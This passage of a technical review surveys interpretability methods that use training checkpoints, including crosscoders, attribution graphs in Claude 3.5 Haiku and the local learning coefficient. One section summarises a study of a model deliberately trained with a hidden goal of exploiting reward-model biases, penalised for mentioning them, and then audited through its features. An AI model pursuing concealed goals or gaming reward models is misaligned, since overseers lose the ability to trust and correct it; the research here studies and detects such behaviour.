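| The word part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues read such lists as a move from particular word parts to more general grammatical categories. The first and third rows fit this well, but the second doesn't, because a feature for "man" matters early, almost stops mattering and then matters again. The numbers are shares, so they don't show how large the effects are. Prepositions could have a share of 0.99 at the last checkpoint while hardly affecting the verb there, if they had affected it even less at earlier checkpoints. The researchers reduced this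 risk by selecting the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

Crosscoders may miss some changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on narrow material, such as false facts, and found that standard crosscoders consistently failed to recover the features responsible for the new behaviour. Frequent features that both models share reduce the reconstruction error the most, so they use up the limited number of active features, and small or rare changes are left out. Nobody has shown the same failure between pretraining checkpoints, where the changes are much larger, but a rare feature could plausibly be missed there too.

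| Claim | Support left without intermediate checkpoints | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Most features that emerge in Pythia begin to form around step 1,000 | None | Essential |
| Previous-token features form before induction features | None | Essential |
| The features of finished models are mostly products of training | Most of it: untrained networks yield mainly single-token features. Lost: the sight of early features fading as others form | Corroborating |
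| Finished models use interpretable features to make verbs agree | Most of it: earlier work with dictionaries from finished models. Lost: these crosscoders, which depend on intermediate checkpoints | Corroborating |

Researchers have therefore mostly used the trajectories to find when kinds of features they already knew from finished models appear during training. The results add some support to the view that such features are learned. They haven't overturned the description of any feature in the 2023 or 2024 papers, but they couldn't easily do so, because none of the trajectory studies follows the models in which Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues found those features.

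### Dates that depend on the output matrix

The work by He and colleagues, from October 2026, does make a correction, but to the dates. A model's logits come from multiplying its last hidden state h (the residual stream after the final layer) by an output matrix, which has one row w for each token. Training changes both. Between two checkpoints, a token's logit changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

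so a model can begin to give the right answer because its hidden state has improved, because the output matrix has, or both.

Suppose the hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" is (1, 1), and the output matrix's row for "are" minus its row for "is" is (0.2, −0.5). The model then scores "is" 0.3 higher than "are". If the difference between the rows later becomes (0.6, −0.1), the same hidden state gives "are" a score 0.5 higher than "is". Something similar happens in Pythia 1B, where the hidden state for this phrase at step 1,000 leads to "is" with the output matrix from that step and to "are" with the final one.

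He et al. applied a crosscoder to the rows of the output matrix, rather than to activations, to follow the matrix through training. They used 32 checkpoints from each of four models: Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, and OLMo 2 7B. The dictionaries explained 81 to 92 per cent of the variance, using about 1 to 2 per cent of their features for an average row. In the Pythia models, the matrix reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. During this time, word categories such as animal nouns became readable from its rows.

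During the training of Pythia 1B and 6.9B, probes could detect from the hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural before the models' outputs reflected it. Using output matrices from other intermediate checkpoints didn't make the outputs reflect it either. Testing the models' answers would therefore suggest that they learned this later than they did.

The same ambiguity affects some of the evidence above. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints partly by accuracy and measured how features affected the model's output probabilities. A feature might have a small effect at 1 billion tokens, around step 500, because the output matrix didn't yet translate it into output probabilities. Dahiya and Blondin's finding that early Pythia models prefer the wrong name is also based on logits. The output matrix can't be the whole explanation there, because transplanting one attention head from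 the finished model reversed the preference on many sentences without changing the matrix.

He and colleagues tested the idea by training small 31-million-parameter models from the same starting weights on the same data, varying how fast the output matrix learned. When it learned faster, the gap between what probes could read from the hidden states and what the model answered closed sooner, while the final loss hardly changed. They trained each model only once, so the exact timing may vary. But two training recipes that produce equally good models could still make the same ability appear in the models' answers at different times, even if the hidden states acquired it at the same time.

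## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary of features shows what a model represents, but not how one feature leads to another. Attribution graphs are meant to trace those connections for one prompt at a time. Anthropic introduced them in March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explained the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Both papers analyse finished models. A few later studies compare a model before and after a change to its weights, but following these graphs through pretraining is much harder.

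### How to build a graph

The method starts with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reads what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so it imitates the layer's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x_m is the residual stream at layer m, the feature activations there and the predicted MLP output at layer n are

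a_m = JumpReLU(E_m x_m)

ŷ_n = Σ_(m≤n) D_(m→n) a_m

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training adjusts the encoder matrices E and decoder matrices D to bring every ŷ_n close to the real MLP output, and a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

The remaining steps apply to a single prompt:

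1. Build a "local replacement model" by substituting the transcoder's features for the MLP layers. Fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model, along with the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. Then add an error term at each layer and token to make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong. On this prompt, the result gives exactly the same output as the original model.
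2. Compute the linear effect of each active feature on each later one.
3. Prune the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
4. Group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".
5. Change some of these features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Fixing the attention patterns makes step 2 possible, because everything between one feature and the next is then linear. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

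A(s→t) = a_s Σ_n d_(s,n)ᵀ J_n e_t

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_(s,n) is the vector s writes to the MLP output at layer n, and e_t is the vector t uses to read the residual stream. J_n accounts for every route from that output to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The sum over n runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and writes to two layers before a "Texas" feature, and the products d_(s,n)ᵀ J_n e_t for those layers are 0.3 and 0.5. The edge weight is 2 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 1.6. If the Texas feature also receives 0.5 from a "state" feature and −0.3 from an error term, its total input is 1.8, and it is active if its threshold is below 1.8.

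To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. They then calculate each node's influence by adding up the strength of every path from it to the output. If the output gets 40 per cent of its input directly from "Texas" and 60 per cent from "say Austin", which in turn gets half of its input from "Texas", the influence of "Texas" is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Pruning typically removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20 per cent. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group features. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

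### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the graph. On the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The other connects Dallas directly to Austin, without the intermediate step of identifying Texas.

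The researchers tested the longer route by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features mostly unchanged.

For the main test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, although some required stronger interventions.

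The change in the answer is better evidence than the changes in other features. When researchers alter a feature that writes to several layers, they hold the MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer. With attention also fixed, the direct effect on a feature within that range has to match the graph, because both come from the same linear calculation. So the weakening of the Texas features may confirm little. The answer "Sacramento" was not guaranteed in this way, because it depended on how the later layers of the original model processed the new information. The swap shows that a representation of the state helps determine the answer, but not how much this route normally contributes compared with the direct one.

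### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that led naturally to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the features for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time.

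In the case the researchers examined most closely, the intervention worked only at the line break, so the features probably don't just make the word more likely wherever they are active. The features also influenced earlier words in the line, such as the "like" that led up to "rabbit". This is good evidence that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed them in the others, or the model may not always plan.

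### How much the graphs capture

Ameisen and colleagues first tested the transcoder in a small 18-layer model, without error terms or fixed attention. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on about 50 per cent of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

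The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent in the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent in Haiku. Error terms in the graph make up the difference exactly, but nobody can interpret them. For an obfuscated request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what led Haiku to refuse.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of input to influential nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without meeting an error term. On a representative prompt, the 18-layer model's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is lower because an error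 term at any step excludes the whole path. If 80 per cent of the input can be traced at each of two steps, only 64 per cent can be traced through both.

The replacement can match the original model's output exactly and still work differently. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the graph from separate transcoders showed a chain in which features for the city and the country reinforced each other through several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer, because its features can write directly to all later layers. The resulting graph was easier to read, but it misrepresented the computation if the original model does use such a chain.

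The researchers therefore compared the graphs with the effects of ablating features. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a separate test, they perturbed the activations in both models, and the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so the graphs are more reliable for short chains than for long ones.

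Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even on those prompts they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published cases were selected from these successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

### The missing account of attention

The most serious gap comes from fixing the attention patterns. A graph shows what information an attention head moves, but not why the head attends to that position. Ameisen and colleagues use induction as an example. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came before it. Elhage and colleagues had already explained that step in a two-layer model in 2021,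 so Ameisen and colleagues say one might even see this case as a regression.

Attribution graphs have a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chooses option B, 1945. The graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because it attends to the "B" in the list, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

*CLT-Forge*, a 2026 library for training cross-layer transcoders, cites later work on sparse attention, in which researchers train a model further to simplify its attention patterns. This could make attention easier to trace, though researchers would then be explaining a modified model.

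### Replies and later tools

Researchers outside Anthropic can now build these graphs for open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library for finding circuits made of transcoder features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) compares the structure of the graphs for correct and incorrect reasoning steps.

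*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces the manual work of grouping and labelling features. This would also make it easier to compare many graphs, which a study of training would require.

There is less agreement on whether transcoders are the best starting point. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did better than separate ones for each layer, and that both did much better than single neurons. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the Gemma Scope project found transcoders strictly worse than sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The review adds that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with. Even if a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations more accurately, it could be less useful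 for attribution graphs because it doesn't replace the computation that produced them.

### Claims about training without checkpoints

The claims about Haiku's circuits come from studying a finished model, so the grade is *unused*. Lindsey and colleagues also make claims about how training formed these circuits. For example, they claim that Haiku learned about separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected them to general features for "harmful requests", which trigger refusals.

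The evidence is that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features, and that the general features are active mainly in conversations between a user and the assistant. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it well, because a dictionary trained without such conversations could miss refusal features regardless of when the model learned them. A better test would be to fit dictionaries to the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same mixture of text.

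| Claim | Support left without checkpoints | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku reaches "Austin" partly through a representation of Texas | All of it: the graph and the swap to California | Unused |
| Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line | All of it: features at the line break and interventions on them | Unused |
| Fine-tuning built general "harmful request" features from concepts learned in pretraining | All of it, though the evidence is weak: comparisons of dictionaries and of the contexts that activate features | Unused |

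### A model with a known hidden goal

One case concerns a different model, which Sam Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Its training data included fictional documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases but not others, and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that its general aim was to please reward models.

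Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining data and the fictional documents. One feature responded to descriptions of the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the topic. When they removed the conversation format from the same messages, it was active in only one. Five other features related to the biases showed a similar difference.

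These features also affected the model's behaviour. After writing a poem, the model had about a 48 per cent chance of beginning an extra verse about the poem, and suppressing the features reduced this to about 12 per cent. In an answer about law schools, the model went on to recommend calling the emergency services in 42 per cent of samples and to recommend voting in 56 per cent. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6 and 0 per cent respectively.

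The chocolate bias, which the model had been directly trained to show, worked somewhat differently. When the model recommended chocolate for a soup, most of the support came from ordinary recipe features rather than features for reward-model biases. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". Lindsey and colleagues infer that training created a direct habit alongside the general goal.

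The researchers knew what goal to look for from the model's training data and procedure, not from saved weights, so checkpoints are again *unused*. The case was a useful check on the method because the features and their effects matched this known goal, but it is much weaker evidence that someone could find an unknown goal this way. A reader who replied to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post about the papers, hoped to see the method tried in hard auditing games, where investigators have to find a problem that others have planted.

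Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning probably created the link between the assistant and the biases. This is plausible, because the documents described the biases and fine-tuning taught the model to act on them as the assistant. But they report no graph of the model before fine-tuning, so they couldn't observe the change.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, did compare a model before and after fine-tuning. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it trained to reason at length. Instead of fitting a transcoder to each model, they trained small "adapters" to represent only the difference between their MLP layers:

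MLP_after(x) ≈ MLP_before(x) + T(x)

Every feature in the adapter T therefore represents something that fine-tuning changed, so there is no need to match features between two dictionaries. The attention layers come from the fine-tuned model. To check that these layers weren't responsible for the new behaviour, the researchers combined them with the original MLP layers. The hybrid showed little sign of extended reasoning, and its top prediction differed from the fine-tuned model's on 28.5 per cent of tokens. Adding the adapters reduced this to between 9.2 and 13.6 per cent, depending on how many features could be active. The adapters also typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the gain in accuracy on reasoning tests.

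Hu and colleagues then used attribution graphs to trace the fine-tuned model's frequent use of words like "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.4 per cent of the total. Removing these features from the adapters cut the length of answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four tests. Suppressing them in the fine-tuned model itself also shortened its answers, but slightly reduced its accuracy.

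This is strong evidence that fine-tuning changed how the MLP layers produce these words. It doesn't show whether the model already represented the situations that trigger them, because a new feature in the adapter can respond to an old representation.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, made a much smaller change by editing the weights of Gemma 2 2B to replace a single fact, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They then compared graphs from before and after the edit, using the same transcoder for both. The model isn't trained further, but the comparison tests whether a transcoder still works after the weights change.

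On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by about 0.06 (medians over 20 edits). Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. Training the transcoder further on the edited model's activations didn't restore the replacement score, but the researchers used general encyclopedia text for this training, which may have contained too little about the edited facts to help.

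Comparing the graphs was also difficult. Across 500 edits, 94.4 per cent of the features in the new graph at a given token counted as newly active. When Friedman and Song counted only changes larger than almost all those on the unedited facts, the share fell to 14 per cent. Without a similar baseline, researchers comparing two checkpoints could mistake ordinary variation for a new mechanism.

They then activated the highest-scoring features in the original model. The top 5 per cent raised the logit of the new answer by 9.98, while the same number of features chosen by their overall influence in the graph raised it by 5.90. Their method had no clear advantage at suppressing the old answer. Differences between graphs can therefore help to find what changed, though simpler methods sometimes work equally well.

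### Following graphs through pretraining

A brief search on 6 December 2026 found no study that computes attribution graphs over pretraining checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits of attention heads through training, but not circuits of transcoder features. Bayazit and colleagues followed individual features across checkpoints and left circuits to future work. Lindsey and colleagues ask how planning emerges during training and whether it appears abruptly.

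So far, researchers have compared models of different sizes instead of checkpoints from one model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces transcoder circuits in four sizes of Qwen-3, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies planning in the same family. These comparisons can't replace checkpoints, because a small finished model may not resemble an early version of a large one.

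The main obstacle is that a transcoder imitates one particular set of weights. There are several ways to apply the method to a series of checkpoints, and each has a cost:

- Training a separate transcoder for each checkpoint is expensive and leaves the problem of matching features between dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a processor used in data centres. One with 5 million features for the 9B model takes about 3,844 hours. At 32 checkpoints, the number Ge and colleagues used for Pythia, the totals would be about 6,700 and 123,000 hours.
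- Using the final transcoder throughout would be cheap, but it would probably fail on early checkpoints. Changing one fact was enough to lower the replacement score considerably, and the changes during pretraining are far larger.
- Training one transcoder on all the checkpoints would avoid the matching, as crosscoders do, but it would have to imitate the MLP layers accurately at every stage.
- Adapters between neighbouring checkpoints would show what changed in each interval. They work well when most of the computation stays the same, which is less likely early in pretraining.

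Researchers can also build the graphs from the model's own neurons, which need no transcoder and keep their positions throughout training. Ameisen and colleagues say this can still produce useful insights, although neurons are harder to interpret.

None of these options would solve the problem with attention. Graphs built while a model's induction heads were forming would probably show a connection appearing between the first "Sally" and the prediction of the second. They wouldn't show the model learning to attend to the word after "Aunt", so researchers would still have to study the attention heads separately at each checkpoint.

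## What developmental interpretability has found from training trajectories

In developmental interpretability, researchers look for moments in training when a network changes, then ask what formed. The usual approach starts with finding a mechanism in the finished network and then working out when it formed. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed the programme as a contribution to AI safety. Researchers have since used it to divide the training of small transformers into stages and to find a few structures that nobody had described before. They haven't yet predicted a change in a network before it happened, and an outside test on a larger model gave mixed results.

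### The bet on phase transitions

The programme depends on the hypothesis that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions, or sudden shifts between different kinds of solution, for researchers to explain the network one transition at a time. Its founders expected this to be true but said they still had to check it. Induction heads were one of their two main examples. For safety, they hoped to tell evaluators when and where to look for structural changes, and ideally to stop training when a dangerous capability began to form.

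A commenter on the post, johnswentworth, thought this undersold the idea and argued that transitions are the most important moments to detect. A network changes slowly between transitions, so people can see where it is heading, but such extrapolation fails at the transitions themselves.

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways the programme could fail:

- Only a small share of important structures form in transitions.
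- Transitions happen almost constantly, and nobody can tell which ones matter.
- Each transition involves most of the network, so it is no easier to understand than the whole.
- The structures that form can't be pieced together into an account of the finished network.

In a later review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in AI alignment but doubted that phase transitions should be its central focus. The underlying theory might explain generalisation whether or not networks learn in sudden steps. Kosoy also pointed out that the theory describes ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent.

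Daniel Murfet, one of the field's founders, guessed that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition, so researchers don't have to "rewind" training and watch the structure form step by step. If so, one checkpoint from the right moment might be enough to explain a structure, but researchers would still need a series of checkpoints to find that moment.

### What the local learning coefficient measures

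The programme's main tool is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how freely the weights can change without increasing the loss. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe that deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same function.

Let w* be a setting of the weights at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks roughly as

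V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant. (Some cases have an extra logarithmic factor.) With a single weight and a minimum at zero, we can work out λ directly:

- If the loss is w², it is at most ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The length of this interval is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4). Its length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first interval shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, while the second shrinks only from 0.63 to 0.2. The data constrain the weight less tightly in the second case.

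The steepness of the loss doesn't affect λ. For a loss of 100w², the interval is a tenth as long as for w², but it shrinks at the same rate, so λ is still 1/2. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss is (u + v)², λ is 1/2 even though there are two weights, because the loss depends only on their sum. A lower λ therefore means a simpler solution, in the sense that the data determine fewer things about it.

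The theory also gives a reason to expect sudden changes. In Bayesian learning from n examples, the most probable region of weights is approximately the one with the lowest value of nL + λ ln n, where L is the region's loss. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A but a coefficient λ that is 10 higher. A is more probable up to about 9,100 examples, and B is more probable after that. Adding data can therefore be enough to shift the balance of probability quickly from A to B.

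For a real network, nobody can calculate the volume directly. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used an existing estimator based on random sampling:

λ̂ = nβ (average loss of sampled weights − loss at w*)

The probability of sampling a setting w is proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

so settings with low loss that lie near w* are the most likely. The number β controls the preference for low loss, and γ controls the pull back towards w*. In practice, a program starts at w* and repeatedly takes a small step that combines the gradient of the loss, the pull and random noise.

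The estimator gives the right answers for the two simple losses. Without the pull, the sampled weights have an average loss of 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4.

Researchers can estimate the coefficient of a finished network from its final weights and some data, but they need a series of checkpoints from training to claim that it rose, fell or levelled off.

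The definition of the local learning coefficient assumes that the weights w* are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when the sampler was pulled strongly enough toward w*. But nobody knows the true coefficient of a transformer, so a stable estimate could be consistently wrong.

### Stages in two small transformers

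Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient as two models trained. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, similar to the models in which researchers first described induction heads. The other had about 50,000 parameters. It was given pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. Hoogland's team marked a stage boundary wherever the coefficient levelled off, then looked for other changes within each stage.

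| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 0 to 900: learns which token tends to follow which | Steps 0 to 1,000: learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500: learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position | 1,000 to 40,000: learns to use the examples |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500: previous-token heads develop | 40,000 to 126,000: gets worse on unusually large inputs |
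| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000: induction heads form and in-context learning improves | 126,000 to 320,000: the same decline continues |
| 5 | After 17,000: no significant change found | After 320,000: no significant change found |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared parts of the residual stream in stage 2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of induction. Other training runs divided into similar stages. In the regression model, simpler measures of the loss's curvature didn't show clear boundaries between stages.

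These results are evidence that the coefficient responds when a network reorganises, but weaker evidence that it could reveal an unfamiliar mechanism. The researchers recognised the induction stages using scores designed for a circuit they already knew, and a bend in the curve doesn't indicate what has changed. They acknowledge that smaller developments may not show up in the curve and that they haven't shown a causal connection between changes in the coefficient and changes in structure.

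The coefficient also fell in stage 3 of the language model and in stages 3 and 4 of the regression model. The usual account of transitions, in which a network reduces its loss by becoming more complex, doesn't cover these decreases. In the regression model, many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero, which would make the output insensitive to other weights and could explain part of the decrease. The researchers don't know why the language model became simpler while its previous-token heads were developing.

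### Following individual heads

A single number for the whole network can't show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated a coefficient for each of the 16 heads in the same small language model, sampling new weights for one head at a time while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They could also replace the usual training text with another kind, such as code, to measure how much a head's weights mattered for that kind of text.

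The heads' curves started out similar and diverged during training. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the types of head the researchers had identified from attention patterns and other tests, including previous-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which help predict common token sequences that may have gaps. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more of these sequences, while those with lower coefficients followed simpler rules, such as induction or matching brackets.

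The method also led to a successful prediction. The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients at the end of training, but one had a much higher coefficient on code, so the researchers inferred that it specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head, the examples on which performance fell most without this one contained more punctuation and other structural symbols.

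To look for cooperation between layers, Wang and colleagues used text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only patterns that such a model can learn. During stage 3, the coefficients of the first layer's multigram heads on this text began to fall, while those of the second layer's heads rose. This fits the idea that the first-layer heads were shifting from processing simple sequences to processing more complex ones together with the second layer. Other interpretability techniques supported the existence of this previously unidentified multigram circuit.

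The researchers call studying the heads over time crucial to their method, and it clearly helped them find the circuit. But many of their claims about the finished heads would still hold without it. Heads of the same type also had similar coefficients at the end of training, and the code specialist stood out when they compared the finished model's coefficients.

### Susceptibilities

The programme's next tool measures how a component responds to data, again starting from a single checkpoint. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, defined the susceptibility of a component C to a token y in a context x as

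χ = −Cov(change in overall loss from altering C, loss on y − overall loss)

where Cov is the covariance over randomly sampled weights near w*. If the changes to a head that damage the model overall also make y especially hard to predict, the covariance is positive and χ is negative. The head then appears to help predict y, which the researchers call "expression". A positive χ suggests that it suppresses y.

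Suppose two samples are equally likely. One leaves both quantities at 0, and the other raises the overall loss by 0.2 and the second quantity by 0.5. The average product is 0.05 and the product of the averages is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the covariance is 0.025 and χ is −0.025.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the heads of the small language model on many tokens, then looked for the main patterns of variation. These patterns separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. But a single pattern explained 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. That pattern mostly reflected whether the heads as a group expressed or suppressed a token, so the differences between heads probably lie mainly in the remaining 5 and 1 per cent.

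Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, applied the same measure to four checkpoints, at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. For each token in its context, they computed a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and plotted the lists on a two-dimensional map designed to keep similar lists close together. Induction patterns moved away from other tokens as the induction circuit formed. A group of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens also split off, mostly between steps 900 and 9,000. The researchers call this group the "spacing fin" and link it to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting spacing tokens. The maps looked much the same for three other random seeds.

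The fin was a new finding, but it is visible on the map of the finished model. The earlier checkpoints show when it appeared and make it less likely that the fin is an artifact of a single map.

| Claim | Support left without checkpoints | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The small language model goes through stages with boundaries near steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 | None | Essential |
| It learns common short sequences before it forms induction heads | Very little: shallower finished models use simpler strategies | Essential |
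| Different types of head have different coefficients | Most of it: final coefficients, attention patterns and ablation. Lost: the diverging curves | Corroborating |
| One induction head specialises in code | All of it: coefficients and ablation at the end of training | Unused |
| Susceptibilities separate induction heads from multigram heads | All of it: measurements at one checkpoint | Unused |
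| The model has a distinct structure for spacing tokens | Most of it: the maps of four finished models. Lost: the sight of the group splitting off | Corroborating |

### A test against a known circuit

Researchers have since extended these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) was the first paper to compare the methods at that scale with a mechanism identified by other means, the one Pythia 1B uses to close brackets.

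The researchers first used ablation, probes and patching to find a circuit of 26 heads and MLP layers. The model is only about 60 per cent accurate at the task when there are four types of bracket. But removing the circuit's information about which brackets were open cut accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random information of the same size hardly affected it. They then measured the shape of the loss around each of the model's 144 heads and MLP layers at all 154 checkpoints.

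Ji and colleagues first found that the usual sampling procedure, with standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the area around the original network. A pull toward the original weights could prevent this, but when it was strong enough to do so, the samples reflected almost nothing except the pull. They therefore confined their samples to a region where the predictions barely changed.

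Within that region, the curvature of the loss explained nearly everything, and changes in a component's curvature tended to accompany changes in the effect of ablating it. The median correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.51, but it was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced each component's ablation effect with the median for the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend that the components shared, which is little help in finding the component where a mechanism is forming.

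A second measure counted how many directions the data constrain, which is closer to what the learning coefficient is meant to capture. Its correlation with changes in ablation effects was 0.47 for components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for those inside it. The circuit's components mostly became stronger along directions that were already constrained, so the count did not reflect their growth. Another measure, based on slightly rescaling a component's output, reached a correlation of 0.97, which is less surprising because shrinking an output slightly is much like a small ablation.

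At the end of training, the learning coefficient and ablation ranked components similarly, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, although the researchers hadn't identified a circuit for that text.

The study casts doubt on using these methods to find where an unknown mechanism is forming in a large model, because a rise in one component's curvature may only mean that the whole network is changing. But the study covers one model and one artificial task, and it doesn't refute the stages in the small models, which were identified using a coefficient for the whole network.

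### Changing what forms during training

Altering a structure while the network is learning gives stronger evidence about cause. Chen and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), using language models that learn to fill in hidden words. During a steep fall in the loss, some attention heads began to link words according to their grammatical relations. Accuracy on a test of grammar rose only afterwards. Barez and colleagues report that suppressing these attention patterns during training delayed the grammatical ability.

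The original order of events could have been a coincidence, since many things change while the loss is falling. The delay in the altered models makes this much less likely, so the causal claim depended on training them. It also depended on checkpoints from during training, because the final weights alone don't reveal the order or the delay.

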